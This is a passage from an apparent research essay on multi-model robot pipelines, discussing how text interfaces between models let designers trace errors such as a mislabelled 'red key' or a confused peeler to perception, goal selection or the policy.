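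The boundary between two models is easiest to inspect when they communicate in text. The overview *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) contrasts Hi Robot, in which one model writes the next step for another to carry out, with Helix, in which the slower model passes the faster one a vector. People can check a written step by reading it, but they need a probe or a similar tool to interpret a vector.

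A model can also write text for itself before it acts. *In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a model that wrote an incorrect account of the scene and then moved to the wrong side of a door. The incorrect account is a plausible cause of the error. Researchers could test this by correcting the text, keeping the image the same and checking whether the arm changed course.

### Perception or goal at the interface

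In the pipeline that labeled the red ball a "red key", the part that chose the object had the intended goal of reaching the object that fits the words. A designer can confirm this by correcting the label by hand. If the pipeline then chooses the real key, the choosing part was working properly and the fault came earlier. Because the parts are separate, the designer can tell whether the choosing part had the wrong goal or received the wrong label from perception.

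The same question then arises, more narrowly, about the part that applied the label. It may have mislabeled this one ball as a key because the image was blurred, or its category "key" may include any small object. In the second case, the whole pipeline would reliably and competently go to red balls when asked for red keys. Under a behavioral definition such as Langosco and colleagues', that could still count as goal misgeneralization, even though no part has the goal of reaching balls.

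The choosing part isn't always right to accept the labels. If the real key were hidden and the list contained only one "red key", nothing would indicate a mistake. But the list in the example contained two red keys, and the phrase "the red key" in the instruction implies that there is only one. A more careful design would have looked more closely or asked which key was meant. The error may belong to the labeling part, the choosing part or the connection between them, depending on which part the designers made responsible for detecting such conflicts.

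When the parts communicate in words, the receiving part may have to find the object again. GPT-6 Astra identified the peeler and described it correctly, but the policy still had to connect "the green-handled peeler" to something in its own camera images. It may have confused the two tools, ignored the new words, or had a tendency to pick up knives. The text exchange shows that the last error happened after GPT-6 Astra's message, but the reason for it is as unclear as it would be in any end-to-end policy.

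Giving the policy the object's position would remove the need to interpret a description, but only if the policy uses the position. In *HiVLA*, the policy receives both a phrase and a box around the target. The policy tolerated errors in the box well but followed wrong instructions closely, so a correct box may not prevent a mistake when the words are wrong. Li and colleagues' repair test went further, using an agent to bring the gripper to the right object, which left the policy almost no choice.
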